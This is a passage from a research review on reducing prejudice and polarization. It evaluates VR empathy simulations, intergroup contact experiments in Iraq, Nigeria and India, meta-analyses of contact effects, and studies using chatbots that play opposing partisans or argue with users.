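A more recent review, *Exploring the Impact of Immersive Media on Prosociality*, covers 85 studies published up to 2024 and looks only at responses to groups that face exclusion or stigma. It reports a small-to-moderate overall benefit and, again, more change in emotional than in cognitive empathy. By contrast, Buonaiuto's average effect for computer avatars on attitudes and behaviour was −0.01. The two results may differ less than they appear to, because only the 85-study average includes empathy, which headsets change most easily.

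Tassinari and colleagues' review includes 54 studies of interventions aimed at reducing prejudice, and it describes at least eight in which some measure of prejudice got worse. Several of these are weak evidence, including one that had 16 participants and found only a trend. But the increases occurred in studies of race, gender, mental illness and politics, and they were more common when people embodied an outgroup member than when they met one.

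### A browser game and a paper maze

Perspective-taking games may not need a headset. In Hungary, researchers randomly assigned young adults to play either an online game in which they took the perspective of Roma people, a minority who face widespread hostility there, or an unrelated game. According to *Seeing the World Through the Other's Eye*, the perspective-taking game reduced prejudice by half the difference in prejudice between far-right and centre-right voters, and the effect lasted at least a month. Players also became less hostile to refugees, and intentions to vote for the far-right party fell by 10%.

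Almost no headset study has a record this good, and the Roma game costs a fraction as much. The unrelated game is a reasonable control for the fun of playing, but only one group spent the time thinking about Roma people, so the comparison doesn't show that perspective-taking was responsible. Comparing the Roma game with a version that presented the same facts without a character to play would help, especially since the statistics packet did so well in the homelessness experiment.

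A role-playing book had less success. *When the shoe does not fit* (Kende, 2024) adapted the *Gypsy Maze*, a book whose main character is a Roma teenager. Kende expected it to reduce prejudice among people who habitually consider other points of view, but thought it might increase prejudice among those who don't, because they might blame the character for what happens. In the first experiment, as expected, habitual perspective-takers who read the book were less prejudiced than controls, while other readers were more prejudiced than controls. In the second experiment, the book had no effect on either group.

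Kende predicted the split in advance, so it did not come from searching through subgroups until one showed an effect. But it disappeared when Kende repeated the experiment, which makes it a poor basis for screening people before they take part or for warning that the book harms some of them. The failed repeat is also a reason for caution about the online game's good result, which still needs to be replicated. The book and the game both asked Hungarians to play as a Roma person, and it is unclear why only the game worked. The game may have been better made, or the political climate may have changed.

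Role-playing games are now moving into headsets too. In *Using a virtual reality role-playing game to enhance interaction dynamics*, Crone, Kallen and Richardson (2026) use such a game to try to improve attitudes toward transgender people. Given the pooled results, the important comparison in such work is between the headset game and the same game on an ordinary screen.

### What a short simulation leaves out

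Most people in these experiments had hardly worn a headset before, and novelty could distort the results in either direction. Excitement may make an experience more memorable, but it may also distract. Herrera and colleagues use distraction to explain why their headset group felt no extra empathy in the second experiment, where most participants were first-time users. The few results from repeated exposure don't suggest that the effect depends on novelty. In the Tai Chi study, the number of sessions did not affect how far implicit bias fell.

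Demand effects are probably the bigger problem. Tassinari and colleagues rated the risk of bias from participants' expectations as high or unclear in over 80% of the 64 studies, mostly because the published reports did not make clear what participants could have guessed. Herrera and colleagues sensibly left the room while people decided whether to sign the petition.

Another objection is that the simulation may misrepresent the experience even when it works. Herrera and colleagues acknowledge that 15 minutes can't convey hunger or desperation, and participants know they will soon take the headset off. The critic Grant Bollmer, whom Ventura and colleagues cite, goes further, arguing that virtual reality doesn't meaningfully acknowledge another person's experience, despite claims that it does.

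Older simulations of disability show how a brief imitation can mislead. Blindfolding people to imitate blindness increased their empathic concern, but it also reinforced stereotypes and led them to see disabled people as less capable. A few minutes in a blindfold introduces people to the initial difficulties of blindness, but not to the skills blind people develop over years. In another experiment, listening to 15 minutes of intrusive sounds meant to imitate schizophrenia worsened participants' attitudes toward people with the illness.

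Designers can reduce the problem by giving members of the group more say in what users see. *A Path Out* (2025) tested *Path Out*, a video game by a Syrian who tells the story of escaping the war. In a small study of a wheelchair simulation, included in Tassinari and colleagues' review, bias against disabled people fell further when the narrator was disabled. Documentaries such as *Clouds Over Sidra* avoid part of the problem because Sidra speaks about her own life and viewers do not have to pretend to be her.

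Herrera and colleagues likewise based their story on a documentary and on interviews with homeless people, which makes the story more accurate. But they measured only how close participants felt to homeless people and what participants were willing to sign. They didn't check whether participants had become better at predicting what homeless people would say they need.

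## Mixed football teams in Iraq and the wider evidence on contact

Unlike the homelessness simulation, in which participants met no homeless people, intergroup contact brings members of different groups together without asking them to imagine anything. The psychologist Gordon Allport proposed in 1954 that such meetings can reduce prejudice, an idea psychologists call the *contact hypothesis*.

Allport warned that with casual contact, "the more contact the more trouble". Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, list the four conditions that Allport thought would make contact work: equal status between the groups in the situation, common goals, cooperation to reach them, and the support of authorities, law or custom.

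### A football league after Islamic State

Team sports come close to meeting all four conditions. In *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, Mousa (2020) used them to test the effects of contact after a war. In 2014 the armed group Islamic State drove about 100,000 Christians from their homes in northern Iraq, and many believed their Muslim neighbours had been complicit.

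Mousa organized two-month leagues in two cities for 42 amateur Christian teams. Every team agreed to take extra players who might not be Christian. Mousa ranked the teams by how much their players felt they had in common with Sunni Arabs, paired teams with similar rankings, and randomly assigned one team in each pair to receive three Muslims and the other to receive three more Christians. Every team therefore took in three strangers, and the added Muslims and Christians were about equally skilled. The Muslims had also fled Islamic State.

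A Catholic organization endorsed the leagues, which probably mattered because Mousa's earlier draft, *Creating Coexistence* (2019), reports significant resistance to mixed teams and that only two of 51 teams had been training with Muslims beforehand. Equal status was the weakest of the four conditions, because Muslims made up about a quarter of each mixed squad, and the coaches, captains and most spectators were Christian.

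Mousa then recorded how the Christian players behaved, both within the league and outside it.

| Behaviour | Difference for Christians with Muslim teammates |
|---|---|
| Was willing to join a mixed team next season | 13 percentage points more likely |
| Voted to give a sportsmanship award to a Muslim on another team | 26 points more likely |
| Trained with Muslims at least once a week, six months later | 49 points more likely |
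| Came to a dinner and dance for players of both religions and their families | No detectable difference |
| Used an $8 voucher at a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city 40 minutes away | No detectable difference |
| Gave a $1 survey payment to a neutral charity instead of a Christian one | No detectable difference |

The effect on training is large for a two-month league, but part of it may come from teams staying together, since a Christian who kept training with a mixed team was training with Muslims. Mousa replies that 15% of the mixed teams recruited more Muslims from elsewhere. Staying together therefore can't explain the whole 49-point effect, but it is unclear how much it does explain. The award vote is better evidence that players changed how they saw Muslims, because they could not vote for a teammate. The size of both effects is less certain than their direction. In the 2019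 draft, they were 34 points for training and 16 for voting.

The results do not rule out an effect of contact outside the league. In the draft, the estimated effect on using the restaurant voucher was 8 points, with a p-value of about 0.34, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a third of the time. This implies a 95% confidence interval from about −8 to 24 points, so a useful increase remained possible. However, Mousa also compared behaviour on and off the pitch directly, in an analysis not planned in advance, and found that the league changed behaviour on the pitch by about 30 points more.

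It is less clear that players' attitudes to strangers explain this gap. Eating in Mosul takes petrol, time and some courage, while voting for a fellow player takes none of these. Mousa acknowledges this. A player could have become quite comfortable with unfamiliar Muslims and still not have wanted to drive to a city that Islamic State had recently held.

Attitudes changed little. Christians with Muslim teammates were no more comfortable with having Muslim neighbours and no less likely to blame Muslim civilians for Christian suffering. They did agree more that dividing Iraq into ethnic and religious groups is arbitrary, but people can believe that without trusting their Muslim neighbours.

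The experiment provides little evidence about whether Muslims changed, because the comparison teams had no Muslims. Mousa notes that in much of the Arab world, prejudice among the Muslim majority is a larger problem than prejudice among Christians.

### Computer classes in Kaduna

The Nigerian computer course discussed earlier, which changed behaviour but not attitudes, is a cleaner test of how people treat strangers. Scacco and Warren ran it in Kaduna for their study *Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?* (2018). Riots between Christians and Muslims have killed thousands of people in the city since 2000, and most Muslims now live north of the river and most Christians south of it.

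They randomly sampled 849 men aged 18 to 25 from poor neighbourhoods with a history of violence, so the participants were not just people who volunteer for peace programmes. They also randomly assigned places on the course, mixed or single-religion classes, and, in the mixed classes, a Christian or Muslim laptop partner. The course included no mention of peace or prejudice. Students made flyers and ranked football teams with their partners, and 69% said they had got to know their partner very well.

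Prejudiced attitudes stayed the same. Four to six weeks after the course, men in mixed classes also showed no more empathy or perspective-taking across religious lines than men in single-religion classes. If contact works by helping people see the other side's point of view, the men in mixed classes should have shown more perspective-taking.

The men also played a game in which they split 100 naira (about 50 US cents) with someone they knew only by first name. In Kaduna, people can tell a person's religion from their first name. The averages were as follows.

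| | Given to someone of his own religion | Given to someone of the other religion |
|---|---|---|
| Men not offered the course | 25.7 naira | 23.8 naira |
| Men in single-religion classes | 31.6 naira | 26.2 naira |
| Men in mixed classes | 29.9 naira | 28.3 naira |

Men in mixed classes favoured their own religion much less than men in single-religion classes did, but about as much as men who were not offered the course. The course made men in both kinds of class more generous, but in single-religion classes most of the extra generosity went to people of the same religion. Discrimination therefore increased in those classes, even though the men in them gave slightly more to people of the other religion than men who were not offered the course did. Scacco and Warren suggest that students in single-religion classes bonded with each other, and that mixed classes may help mainly by preventing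 this.

This result may be specific to Kaduna. Lowe's review includes five experiments that compared contact within one's own group to no programme, and on average that contact did no harm.

Each man played ten rounds, some with classmates and others with strangers, so being generous cost the same with either. Across all rounds, mixed classes reduced discrimination by about 70% compared with single-religion classes. With strangers, the reduction was about half and no longer statistically significant, though it remained large and significant among Christians. This suggests that the improvement extended to strangers, but more weakly, which is more encouraging than the Iraqi result.

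Scacco and Warren designed a second game to resemble rioting, in which a person gains a little by costing someone else a lot. Players earned 10 naira for each of another man's 50-naira notes they chose to destroy, and they destroyed something in 66% of rounds. Men offered the course destroyed about 10% less. There was weak evidence that mixed classes also reduced discrimination in what the men destroyed, but there was no meaningful reduction overall in rounds with strangers.

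### How the average effect shrank

Two experiments can't show what contact usually does. In 2006 the psychologists Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp seemed to settle that question by pooling 515 studies and finding an average correlation of 0.21 between more contact and less prejudice. By the usual formula, 2*r*/√(1 − *r*²), that correlation converts to an effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Pettigrew and Tropp also concluded that the reduction in prejudice extended to the outgroup as a whole, and that Allport's conditions helped but were not essential.

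But only 5% of those studies assigned contact at random, and 71% were surveys. People who dislike a group tend to avoid it, so people with more contact will report less prejudice in a survey even if contact changes nobody's mind. Paluck, Green and Green therefore looked only at experiments that measured outcomes at least a day after contact began. They found 27, with an average effect of 0.39.

That seemed to confirm the older result, but larger experiments found smaller effects. The three studies with a *pre-analysis plan*, a detailed plan for analysing the data that researchers register in advance, had an average effect of 0.016, compared with 0.451 in the rest. Three studies are too few to show that contact does almost nothing. They were also about religion, immigrants and transgender people, while some of the others were about disability, where contact seems to work unusually well. The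 gap was still a good reason to examine registered experiments more closely, which later reviews did.

| Review | What it pooled | Average effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp (2006) | 515 studies, mostly surveys | 0.43 |
| Paluck, Green and Green | 27 experiments | 0.39 |
| The same review | Only the 3 with pre-analysis plans | 0.016 |
| Lowe | 25 preregistered experiments that isolate contact | 0.08 |

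Lowe's collection has 41 experiments, but the figure of 0.08 comes from the 25 that varied only the amount of contact with the outgroup, for example by randomly assigning players to mixed or all-Christian teams. In 22 experiments, including some of the 25, Lowe could compare people who got a whole programme, such as job training in mixed classes, with people who got nothing, and the average effect was 0.13. That figure is the better guide for a planner deciding whether to run a programme at all, while 0.08 is more useful for deciding whether an existing programme should mix its groups.

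In the most recent review, *Reducing Prejudice* (2026), Clochard pooled 209 outcomes from 61 papers and found a higher average effect of 0.29, with a confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.37. Clochard also found signs of publication bias and of *p-hacking*, in which researchers try different analyses until a result becomes significant. More precise estimates tended to be smaller, and suspiciously many results fell just past the threshold for significance. Correcting for these problems lowered the average but left it clearly positive.

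Most of the difference between the two reviews comes from which experiments they include. Fewer than 40% of the papers in Clochard's review had a preregistration, and when Clochard used only those, the average fell from 0.29 to 0.15. That drop accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between 0.29 and Lowe's 0.08. Clochard also includes both experiments that isolate contact and experiments that test a whole programme, so 0.15 is best compared with a figure between Lowe's 0.08 and 0.13.

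The choice of outcomes accounts for some of the rest. Lowe used only the main outcomes that researchers had named in advance, while Clochard used the main outcomes in the finished articles, which may be the ones that turned out well. For 13 experiments that also appear in a 2024 version of Clochard's analysis, Lowe's method gives an average of 0.04 where Clochard's gave 0.12. More than half of Clochard's outcomes were measured during or immediately after the contact, before any effect had time to fade. Lowe also includes online contact, which had larger effects and which Clochard leaves out, but this narrows the gap between their averages.

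Some of the gap between registered and unregistered experiments may have causes other than bias, since registered experiments are mostly recent and may deal with harder conflicts. Still, someone planning a programme should expect an effect nearer 0.1 than 0.3, because publication bias and selective reporting would inflate the higher figure.

### Do Allport's conditions matter?

In Lowe's data, the 14 in-person experiments that met all four of Allport's conditions had slightly smaller effects than the full set. Even those that also lasted several hours or more had an average effect of only about 0.05. These results count against the idea that contact disappoints because programmes are badly designed, since programmes that met the conditions should then have done better.

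Two of the most intensive examples come from the Norwegian army, where recruits of equal rank shared rooms and tasks for eight weeks. Living with ethnic minority soldiers improved recruits' opinion of immigrants' work ethic, but not their view of whether immigrants make Norway a better place to live. Men who lived with women had more egalitarian attitudes at first, but the difference disappeared within six months. In Hungary, researchers randomized seating plans in schools, which gave children several hundred hours next to a classmate of another ethnicity or gender. Even with over 2,000 pupils, they detected no effect on discrimination or friendships between ethnic groups.

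Comparing experiments is a weak test of Allport's conditions, however, because the experiments differ in many other ways. Experiments that randomly vary one condition are more informative, and they generally support Allport. In India, Lowe assigned men of different castes to play cricket either on the same team or against each other. Playing together clearly improved how they treated other castes, while playing against each other had negative but uncertain effects. In Mexico, supporters of rival parties did a ten-minute task together, with their answers randomly assigned to count equally or unequally. Both versions made people more tolerant at first, but only the equal version had a lasting effect.

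At a factory in West Bengal, Hindus worked either in all-Hindu teams or in teams that included Muslims. Mixing lowered output on assembly-line tasks that required constant coordination, but those were also the only tasks on which it tended to improve Hindus' attitudes to Muslims. On easier tasks, mixed teams worked just as well as all-Hindu ones, and attitudes stayed the same. Perhaps people had to work through the friction to get to know each other. An employer therefore can't expect a diverse workforce to improve relations without some loss of output.

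Clochard tried to measure the conditions more carefully by asking online participants to score descriptions of the experiments from 0 to 100. The participants judged that no experiment fully met any condition, although most papers had claimed to meet at least one. Experiments with stronger common goals had smaller effects, which contradicts the cricket result. But this is only a correlation, and Clochard suggests that researchers may write up experiments with weak common goals only when the effects are large.

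On this evidence, the conditions improve the effects of contact but don't make them large. Designers should still meet the conditions where possible.

### When contact goes badly

Lowe estimates that about a quarter of future contact programmes would have negative effects, even among those that meet Allport's conditions. The effect of a new programme that isolates contact could plausibly range from about −0.2 to 0.35 standard deviations.

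Two experiments with teenagers and children show how this can happen without any quarrel. In Lebanon, a 12-week support programme put Lebanese and Syrian youths in either mixed or separate classes. Those in mixed classes were less prejudiced two weeks afterwards, but 5 percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture. In West Bengal, boys at a youth camp who had more teammates from the other religion were 0.22 standard deviations less willing to play with a stranger of that religion. Both results came mainly from the dominant group, Lebanese in the first experiment and Hindu in the second. One explanation is that they had already had as much contact as they wanted.

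Even so, both Hindu and Muslim campers had better relations with the other group than boys who stayed at home, and their new friendships lasted at least a year. Lectures about an inclusive Indian identity seem to have been part of the reason, so a programme can succeed even if adding more members of the outgroup does not help.

*Negative contact*, meaning an unpleasant encounter, is a separate problem. Mousa cites work by the psychologist Stefania Paolini and others suggesting that bad encounters affect prejudice more than good ones. If so, a programme in which most meetings go well could still do harm on balance. If, hypothetically, a bad meeting worsened attitudes three times as much as a good one improved them, the programme would do net harm once more than a quarter of meetings went badly.

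In Iraq, Mousa used yellow and red cards to measure hostility on the pitch. Matches between all-Christian and mixed teams had no more cards than other matches, and Christians on the all-Christian teams did not become more prejudiced over the season. These results suggest that contact did not increase hostility in a refereed league backed by a church organization, but they are weaker evidence about contact in ordinary life. Researchers can't easily assign people to unpleasant encounters, so experiments mostly test contact that organizers have tried to make pleasant.

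Exposure without conversation may even increase prejudice. Paluck, Green and Green describe an experiment at American commuter train stations in which the researcher randomly assigned Spanish speakers to wait on the platform without talking to passengers. Prejudice among the non-Hispanic passengers increased.

### From teammates to strangers

Many programmes create friendships but often fail to change how participants treat the rest of the outgroup. Lowe compared outcomes within the same experiment and found that effects on attitudes or behaviour toward the group in general were 0.14 to 0.20 standard deviations smaller than effects on outcomes that included the people participants had met. Only about a dozen experiments allow this comparison, but the result fits what happened in Iraq and conflicts with Pettigrew and Tropp's conclusion that the benefits spread to the wider group more or less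 undiminished.

Some of this caution toward strangers may be reasonable. Suppose a Christian player's uncertainty about how friendly Muslims are on average has a standard deviation τ, and individual Muslims vary around their average with a standard deviation σ. After meeting *n* Muslims at random, he should move his estimate of the average toward what he has seen by a fraction *n*τ²/(*n*τ² + σ²). If τ is a third of σ, three friendly teammates should move it by (3/9)/(3/9 + 1), or a quarter of the way. Because his teammates had agreed to join a Christian team, they were not a random sample, and he should move it less than that.

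This suggests introducing people to more members of the outgroup rather than giving them more time with one. In another Indian experiment, Lowe and others had Hindus work with either the same Muslim for six days or a different one each day. Those with a single partner formed more social and economic ties. Only those who met several Muslims changed their beliefs about Muslims in general, and neither group changed its behaviour toward Muslims in general. Half of the experiments in Lowe's review involved meeting only one person.

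Participants may also fail to connect the person they like with his group. Some psychologists argue that contact generalizes best when people are aware of each other's group and see each other as typical members of it. Others argue that group labels should be played down so that people meet as individuals. Many modern experiments, including the Kaduna classes, play down group differences to limit demand effects. If the first view is right, doing so may also limit how far the effect of contact spreads.

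Changing a whole community may also require reaching people who never take part. Grady, Wolfe and colleagues (2023), in *How contact can promote societal change amid conflict*, tested this in Nigeria, where farmers and pastoralists are in a deadly conflict over land. According to Lowe, ten communities received an 18-month programme and five did not. Mixed committees spent $27,000 on projects such as boreholes, residents discussed the causes of the conflict in public forums, and community leaders received mediation. Most residents took part in none of these activities, but residents of the programme communities later reported better attitudes and greater physical security, and pastoralists were more likely to visit the farmers' markets.

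These outcomes are closer to conflict itself than anything measured in the Iraqi experiment. But with only 15 communities, a few unusual ones could affect the result, and the money and mediation might have worked without the contact. J-PAL's *Can Social Contact Reduce Economic Conflict between Farmers and Herders?* describes a much larger trial that would hold dialogues between the two groups across 189 Nigerian communities and test whether contact reduces conflict when the dispute is economic.

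### Meeting online

Meeting online was the most consistent predictor of a large effect in Lowe's review. The seven online experiments had effects about 0.25 standard deviations larger than the in-person ones, and differences in how long the contact lasted or when researchers measured the outcome did not explain the gap. In six of the seven, people communicated only by text.

Lowe offers three possible reasons for the online advantage. People may feel less anxious typing to an opponent than sitting across from one. Researchers may be able to run online studies more carefully, with participants who pay closer attention. Demand effects may also be stronger online, in which case some of the advantage isn't real.

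The subject matter is another possible reason. Six of the seven experiments brought together supporters of rival parties, and party dislike may be easier to reduce than hostility between ethnic groups. The seventh was about religion and also had a strong positive effect, which counts against this explanation, but one experiment can't rule it out. None of the experiments randomly assigned people to meet online or in person. Lowe recommends doing this because online contact is so much cheaper that it would be the better choice for many programmes even if it were only as effective as meeting in person.

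## Chatbots that speak for the other side

An *outgroup chatbot* takes the place of the willing partner from the opposing group that online contact still requires. It is a language model, the kind of AI program behind ChatGPT, instructed to answer as a typical member of the user's outgroup. In most experiments, the users are Americans and the bot plays a supporter of the other party, so the natural benchmark is a conversation between a real Democrat and a real Republican.

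Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, paired strangers from opposite parties for video calls of about 12 minutes. In their first experiment, all 478 people described their perfect day to a partner from the other party, but only about half of them learned beforehand which party the partner supported. Both groups had a pleasant chat, so any difference came from knowing the partner's party. Those who knew rated the other party's voters 9 points warmer on a feeling thermometer (d = 0.34). Three months later the effect was −0.02. Even on the first day, the conversation had no reliable effect on attitudes to democracy, such as willingness to abandon a candidate who breaks democratic norms.

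In a second experiment with 338 people, the perfect-day talk had a similar benefit (0.41). Other pairs talked about politics, explaining either what they liked about their own party or what they disliked about their partner's. Neither political topic significantly changed warmth. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but people who discussed politics were clearly less warm afterwards than those who discussed their perfect day. People who explained what they liked about their own party also felt less listened to.

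### A partner people avoid less

Lira Luttges and colleagues ran five preregistered studies with a total of 3,960 Americans, including the ten-minute chats and the comparison with cats and dogs described earlier. Another study measured how strongly people wanted to avoid an opponent. Its 608 participants repeatedly chose between talking about immigration with a supporter of the other party for three minutes and writing about their own death for a varying length of time. The researchers adjusted the writing time after each choice until the two options seemed equally unpleasant. Participants had to carry out their final choice, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

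On average, three minutes with a human opponent seemed as bad as 9.65 minutes of thinking about death, while three minutes with a bot seemed as bad as 5.06. The medians were much closer, at 3.38 and 3.00 minutes, so the typical participant minded a human only slightly more than a bot. Most of the gap between the averages comes from a minority who would put up with a great deal to avoid a human opponent. A bot may be especially useful for them, since they are the least likely to join a contact programme.

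Their fears may also be exaggerated. The researchers found no insults or name-calling among the participants who went on to talk to a real opponent about immigration.

### Learning from an inaccurate bot

In the ten-minute study, Democrats and Republicans rated their agreement with six statements about the environment from 1 to 5 and guessed how a typical supporter of the other party would answer. The researchers put the same statements to the two bots, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They calculated each bot's position from the probabilities the model assigned to the five possible answers.

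| Party | Its members' own answers | The other party's guess | The bot's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 3.73 | 2.16 | 3.08 |
| Democrats | 4.15 | 3.96 | 4.58 |

Both bots were about 0.6 standard deviations more extreme than the people they represented. The Republican bot was still a useful guide for Democrats, because it was 0.64 points from Republicans' actual position, while Democrats' average guess was 1.57 points away. A Democrat who moved their guess toward the bot's position would usually have made it more accurate.

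Individual Republicans' guesses were off by 0.70 points on average before the chat and 0.54 afterwards. They improved even though the Democratic bot was 0.43 points from the truth and their own average guess had been only 0.19 points away. This was possible because some Republicans had guessed much too high and others much too low, and these errors largely cancelled out in the average. If they had all adopted the bot's answers, each would have been off by only 0.43, but as a group they would have come to see Democrats as more extreme than they are. A chatbot can therefore make most of its users more accurate and still give them all the same bias.

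As with the rise in warmth, some of the improvement may come from answering the same questions twice. The bots may also have sounded more moderate in conversation than their survey answers suggest. The researchers coded every message and found that only 1.5% reinforced a stereotype of the party. They measured the bots' extremeness on one topic with a model that is now old, so these figures can't be used to estimate how far a current bot would be from the people it represents.

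More accurate beliefs are also unlikely to explain the warmer feelings. The correlation between improved accuracy and increased warmth was a modest 0.22 among Democrats and −0.01 among Republicans. Republicans still warmed to Democrats by about 3.5 points on average, so something else must have changed their ratings.

### The choice of a real conversation

To test behaviour, Lira Luttges and colleagues had 1,069 Democrats and Republicans spend five minutes either discussing immigration with an outgroup bot or arguing with a bot about cats and dogs. Participants then chose between talking with a real supporter of the other party for three minutes and writing about death for three minutes. After the outgroup bot, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% after the other bot. The effect is small, about 0.12 standard deviations (0.06/√(0.61 × 0.39)), but it is more convincing than a change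 in a thermometer rating because people had to go through with their choice.

The bots' instructions make the result harder to interpret. The researchers told the control bot, which discussed cats and dogs, to treat the chat as "an exercise in disagreement and debate" and to look for points to dispute. They told the outgroup bot to be warm, joke a little, show curiosity and admit where its own side gets things wrong. After five minutes of being contradicted, people in the control group may have been less willing to have another conversation with anyone. A better control would be an equally friendly bot that discusses a neutral topic.

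This objection is weaker against the earlier comparison with pets and Space Invaders. The outgroup bot in that comparison had no instructions to be friendly, and people who argued about pets ended up no colder toward Republicans than people who played the video game.

The last of the five studies tested whether the warmth lasts. Among 1,104 Democrats, those who spent five minutes with a Republican bot felt 9.75 points warmer toward Republicans than those who discussed pets (d = 0.46). When 924 of them answered again a week later, the difference was 1.03 points (d = 0.05, confidence interval −0.4 to 2.5).

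Lira Luttges and colleagues argue that a small effect remained, mainly among the most extreme partisans. An analysis of ranks instead of raw ratings found an effect. Pooling these results with a one-week follow-up of the earlier comparison gave an effect of 0.12 overall and 0.26 for the more extreme half of participants. This evidence is weak at best, because the main preregistered test found no significant effect, and the pooled analysis was exploratory and did not adjust for participants' initial warmth. In the last study, that adjustment reduced the estimate from 0.11 to 0.05.

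### Bots that break the party line

Santoro and Broockman found that talking about party differences did little to increase warmth toward the other party. Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest that such talk works better with an AI because nobody is judging the user. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) argue instead that a conversation changes feelings most when someone's opinions differ from those expected of their party.

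In one study, researchers asked 1,983 Americans to describe their position on a political issue of their choice and then discuss it with a chatbot for up to four exchanges. The bot spoke as a supporter of either the user's party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with the user. The main outcome was how much warmer users felt toward their own party than toward the other.

Compared with a bot from the user's own party that agreed with the user, a bot from the other party that agreed reduced this gap by 5.3 points, mostly by raising warmth toward the other party. A bot from the user's own party that disagreed reduced it by 3.1 points, but mainly by making people colder toward their own party, which would not help the other side. A bot from the other party that disagreed reduced it by 3.0 points, but this effect disappeared when the researchers included only people who had correctly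 recognized the bot's position.

It is unclear how much of the 5.3 points is improvement, because the experiment had no neutral conversation for comparison and an ally that agrees with everything might widen the gap. People were also less satisfied with every other version than with the agreeing ally, which could be a problem for anyone who wants users to come back.

Kim and colleagues' explanation also fits the results of Lira Luttges and colleagues, who told participants to find out how the other side thinks, so the conversations were not really debates. Democrats talked to a Republican bot that expressed more concern for the environment than they expected, which was probably closer to meeting an opponent who agrees with them than to having an argument.

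Lira Luttges and colleagues' bot tried to represent a typical Republican or Democrat, whereas Kim and colleagues' agreeing bot supported whatever the user believed. Users came away thinking the other party was 11.3 points closer to them on the issue, on a 100-point scale, but the researchers did not check whether this was true. When 1,627 people answered again at least four weeks later, this effect and almost all the others were no longer detectable.

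### Arguing for and against yourself

Some designers use chatbots as debating partners. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 469 Americans to argue for or against their own view on an issue such as postal voting, with a bot taking the opposite side. Another 58 people wrote essays without a bot.

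At first, arguing for your own view with the bot worked better than arguing against it. It did more to narrow the gap between how people rated those who agreed with them and those who disagreed (d = 0.21), and it moved their own opinions further toward the other side (d = 0.20). Earlier classroom studies had suggested that arguing against your own view makes you more open-minded.

The likely reason is that people who defend their own view hear the case against it from the bot, while people who argue against their own view have to make that case themselves as a fluent opponent defends what they already believe. People who argued against their own view with the bot also reported understanding the other side less well than people who did so in an essay, though this is only suggestive because there were so few essay writers. About 17% of those told to argue against their own view failed to do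 so. The exercise narrowed the gap more when the bot discussed the issue cooperatively instead of trying to win.

Defending one's own view with a chatbot may have reduced support for democratic norms, compared with defending it in an essay (d = 0.35). Many participants started at the top of the scale, where a decline is easier to detect than an improvement, but designers should still check for such a decline.

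Two weeks later, the gap was no longer narrower. Zhu and colleagues had switched to a new issue, so people were rating different opponents. The effect may therefore have failed to generalize as well as faded over time. People who had argued against themselves rated their own tendency to take other perspectives slightly higher by then, but this came from an exploratory analysis with only ten essay writers for comparison.

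Arguing the other side worked better among people. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, had 203 students argue for their own side or the opposite one, either in a live text debate or in writing. Judges tried to spot who was pretending, and students earned more if they were convincing. Arguing the opposite side reduced animosity toward its supporters. About two weeks later, the reduction was still detectable among students who had debated but not among those who had only written.

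The debaters had 25 minutes to prepare, which may explain why arguing the other side helped them more than it helped Zhu and colleagues' participants. The apparent advantage of debate over writing is less certain, because the researchers did not assign the two formats at random and ran the writing sessions, with only 50 students, shortly after the 2024 presidential election.

### Bots that argue without joining a party

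A bot can also dispute a user's opinion without claiming to belong to any group. Hruschka and Appel's *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* reports two experiments with 1,035 Americans, in which a bot argued against each person's most extreme view on gun regulation, energy policy, the budget deficit or the war in Ukraine. One version of the bot was blunt, while another acknowledged the user's points and asked questions. A control group had a pleasant chat about firefighters.

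Both versions made opinions less extreme by almost the same amount compared with the control group (0.28 and 0.27). Their effects on feelings toward people who disagreed differed. The bot that listened raised thermometer ratings of these people by 0.23 standard deviations compared with the firefighter chat, and by 0.55 compared with the blunt bot. The blunt bot therefore backfired, leaving people about 0.3 standard deviations colder than the firefighter chat did. This backfire did not appear on Hruschka and Appel's other measure of feelings, ratings of opponents on traits such as selfishness and intelligence. They measured everything right after the chat, so there is no evidence on whether these effects last.

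In the first of two experiments in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), 811 Americans talked for up to six minutes with either a control bot or a bot designed to move them toward the middle on aid to Ukraine. The persuasive bot moved people 0.39 points closer to the middle of a seven-point scale than the control bot did. The effect was still significant a month later, in a survey that Walter disguised as an unrelated study. Participants said they understood their opponents better, but the bot did not make them like their opponents more, even on the first day.

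The gap between liberals and conservatives shrank by 15% among people who talked to the persuasive bot and stayed the same in the control group. So the control bot doesn't seem to have created part of the difference by pushing people apart, even though it had instructions to make them feel validated and more confident in their opinions.

The second experiment, on immigration, compared the AI with human persuaders, who could earn a dollar for success, and with a page of text containing the same arguments. Walter found no significant difference among the three. But the experiment had no untreated group, and Walter had excluded everyone who started at the midpoint, so people who answered carelessly the second time were likely to move toward the middle anyway. People enjoyed the AI chat most, but it did not make them more generous when they could share a dollar with someone who disagreed with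 them.

### Why some effects lasted and others faded

Five of these research teams followed people up after a conversation with a bot or a human, as did Santoro and Broockman.

| Source | What changed at first | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Santoro and Broockman | Warmth toward the other party's voters | Gone after three months |
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Warmth toward the other party | Mostly gone after a week |
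| Kim and colleagues | Gap in warmth between the parties | Not detectable after at least four weeks |
| Zhu and colleagues | Gap in ratings of allies and opponents | Gone after two weeks, on a new issue |
| Gamba and colleagues | Warmth toward opponents on one issue | Still detectable about two weeks after debating |
| Walter | Position on aid to Ukraine | Still detectable after a month |

Walter's result looks different mainly because it concerns opinions. Gamba and colleagues measured both opinions and feelings. The changes in opinion lasted after both writing and debating, but the reduction in animosity lasted only after debating. People may remember an argument that changed their mind, while a thermometer rating may depend more on recent political news. Santoro and Broockman add that after a friendly conversation people return to the surroundings that made them hostile.

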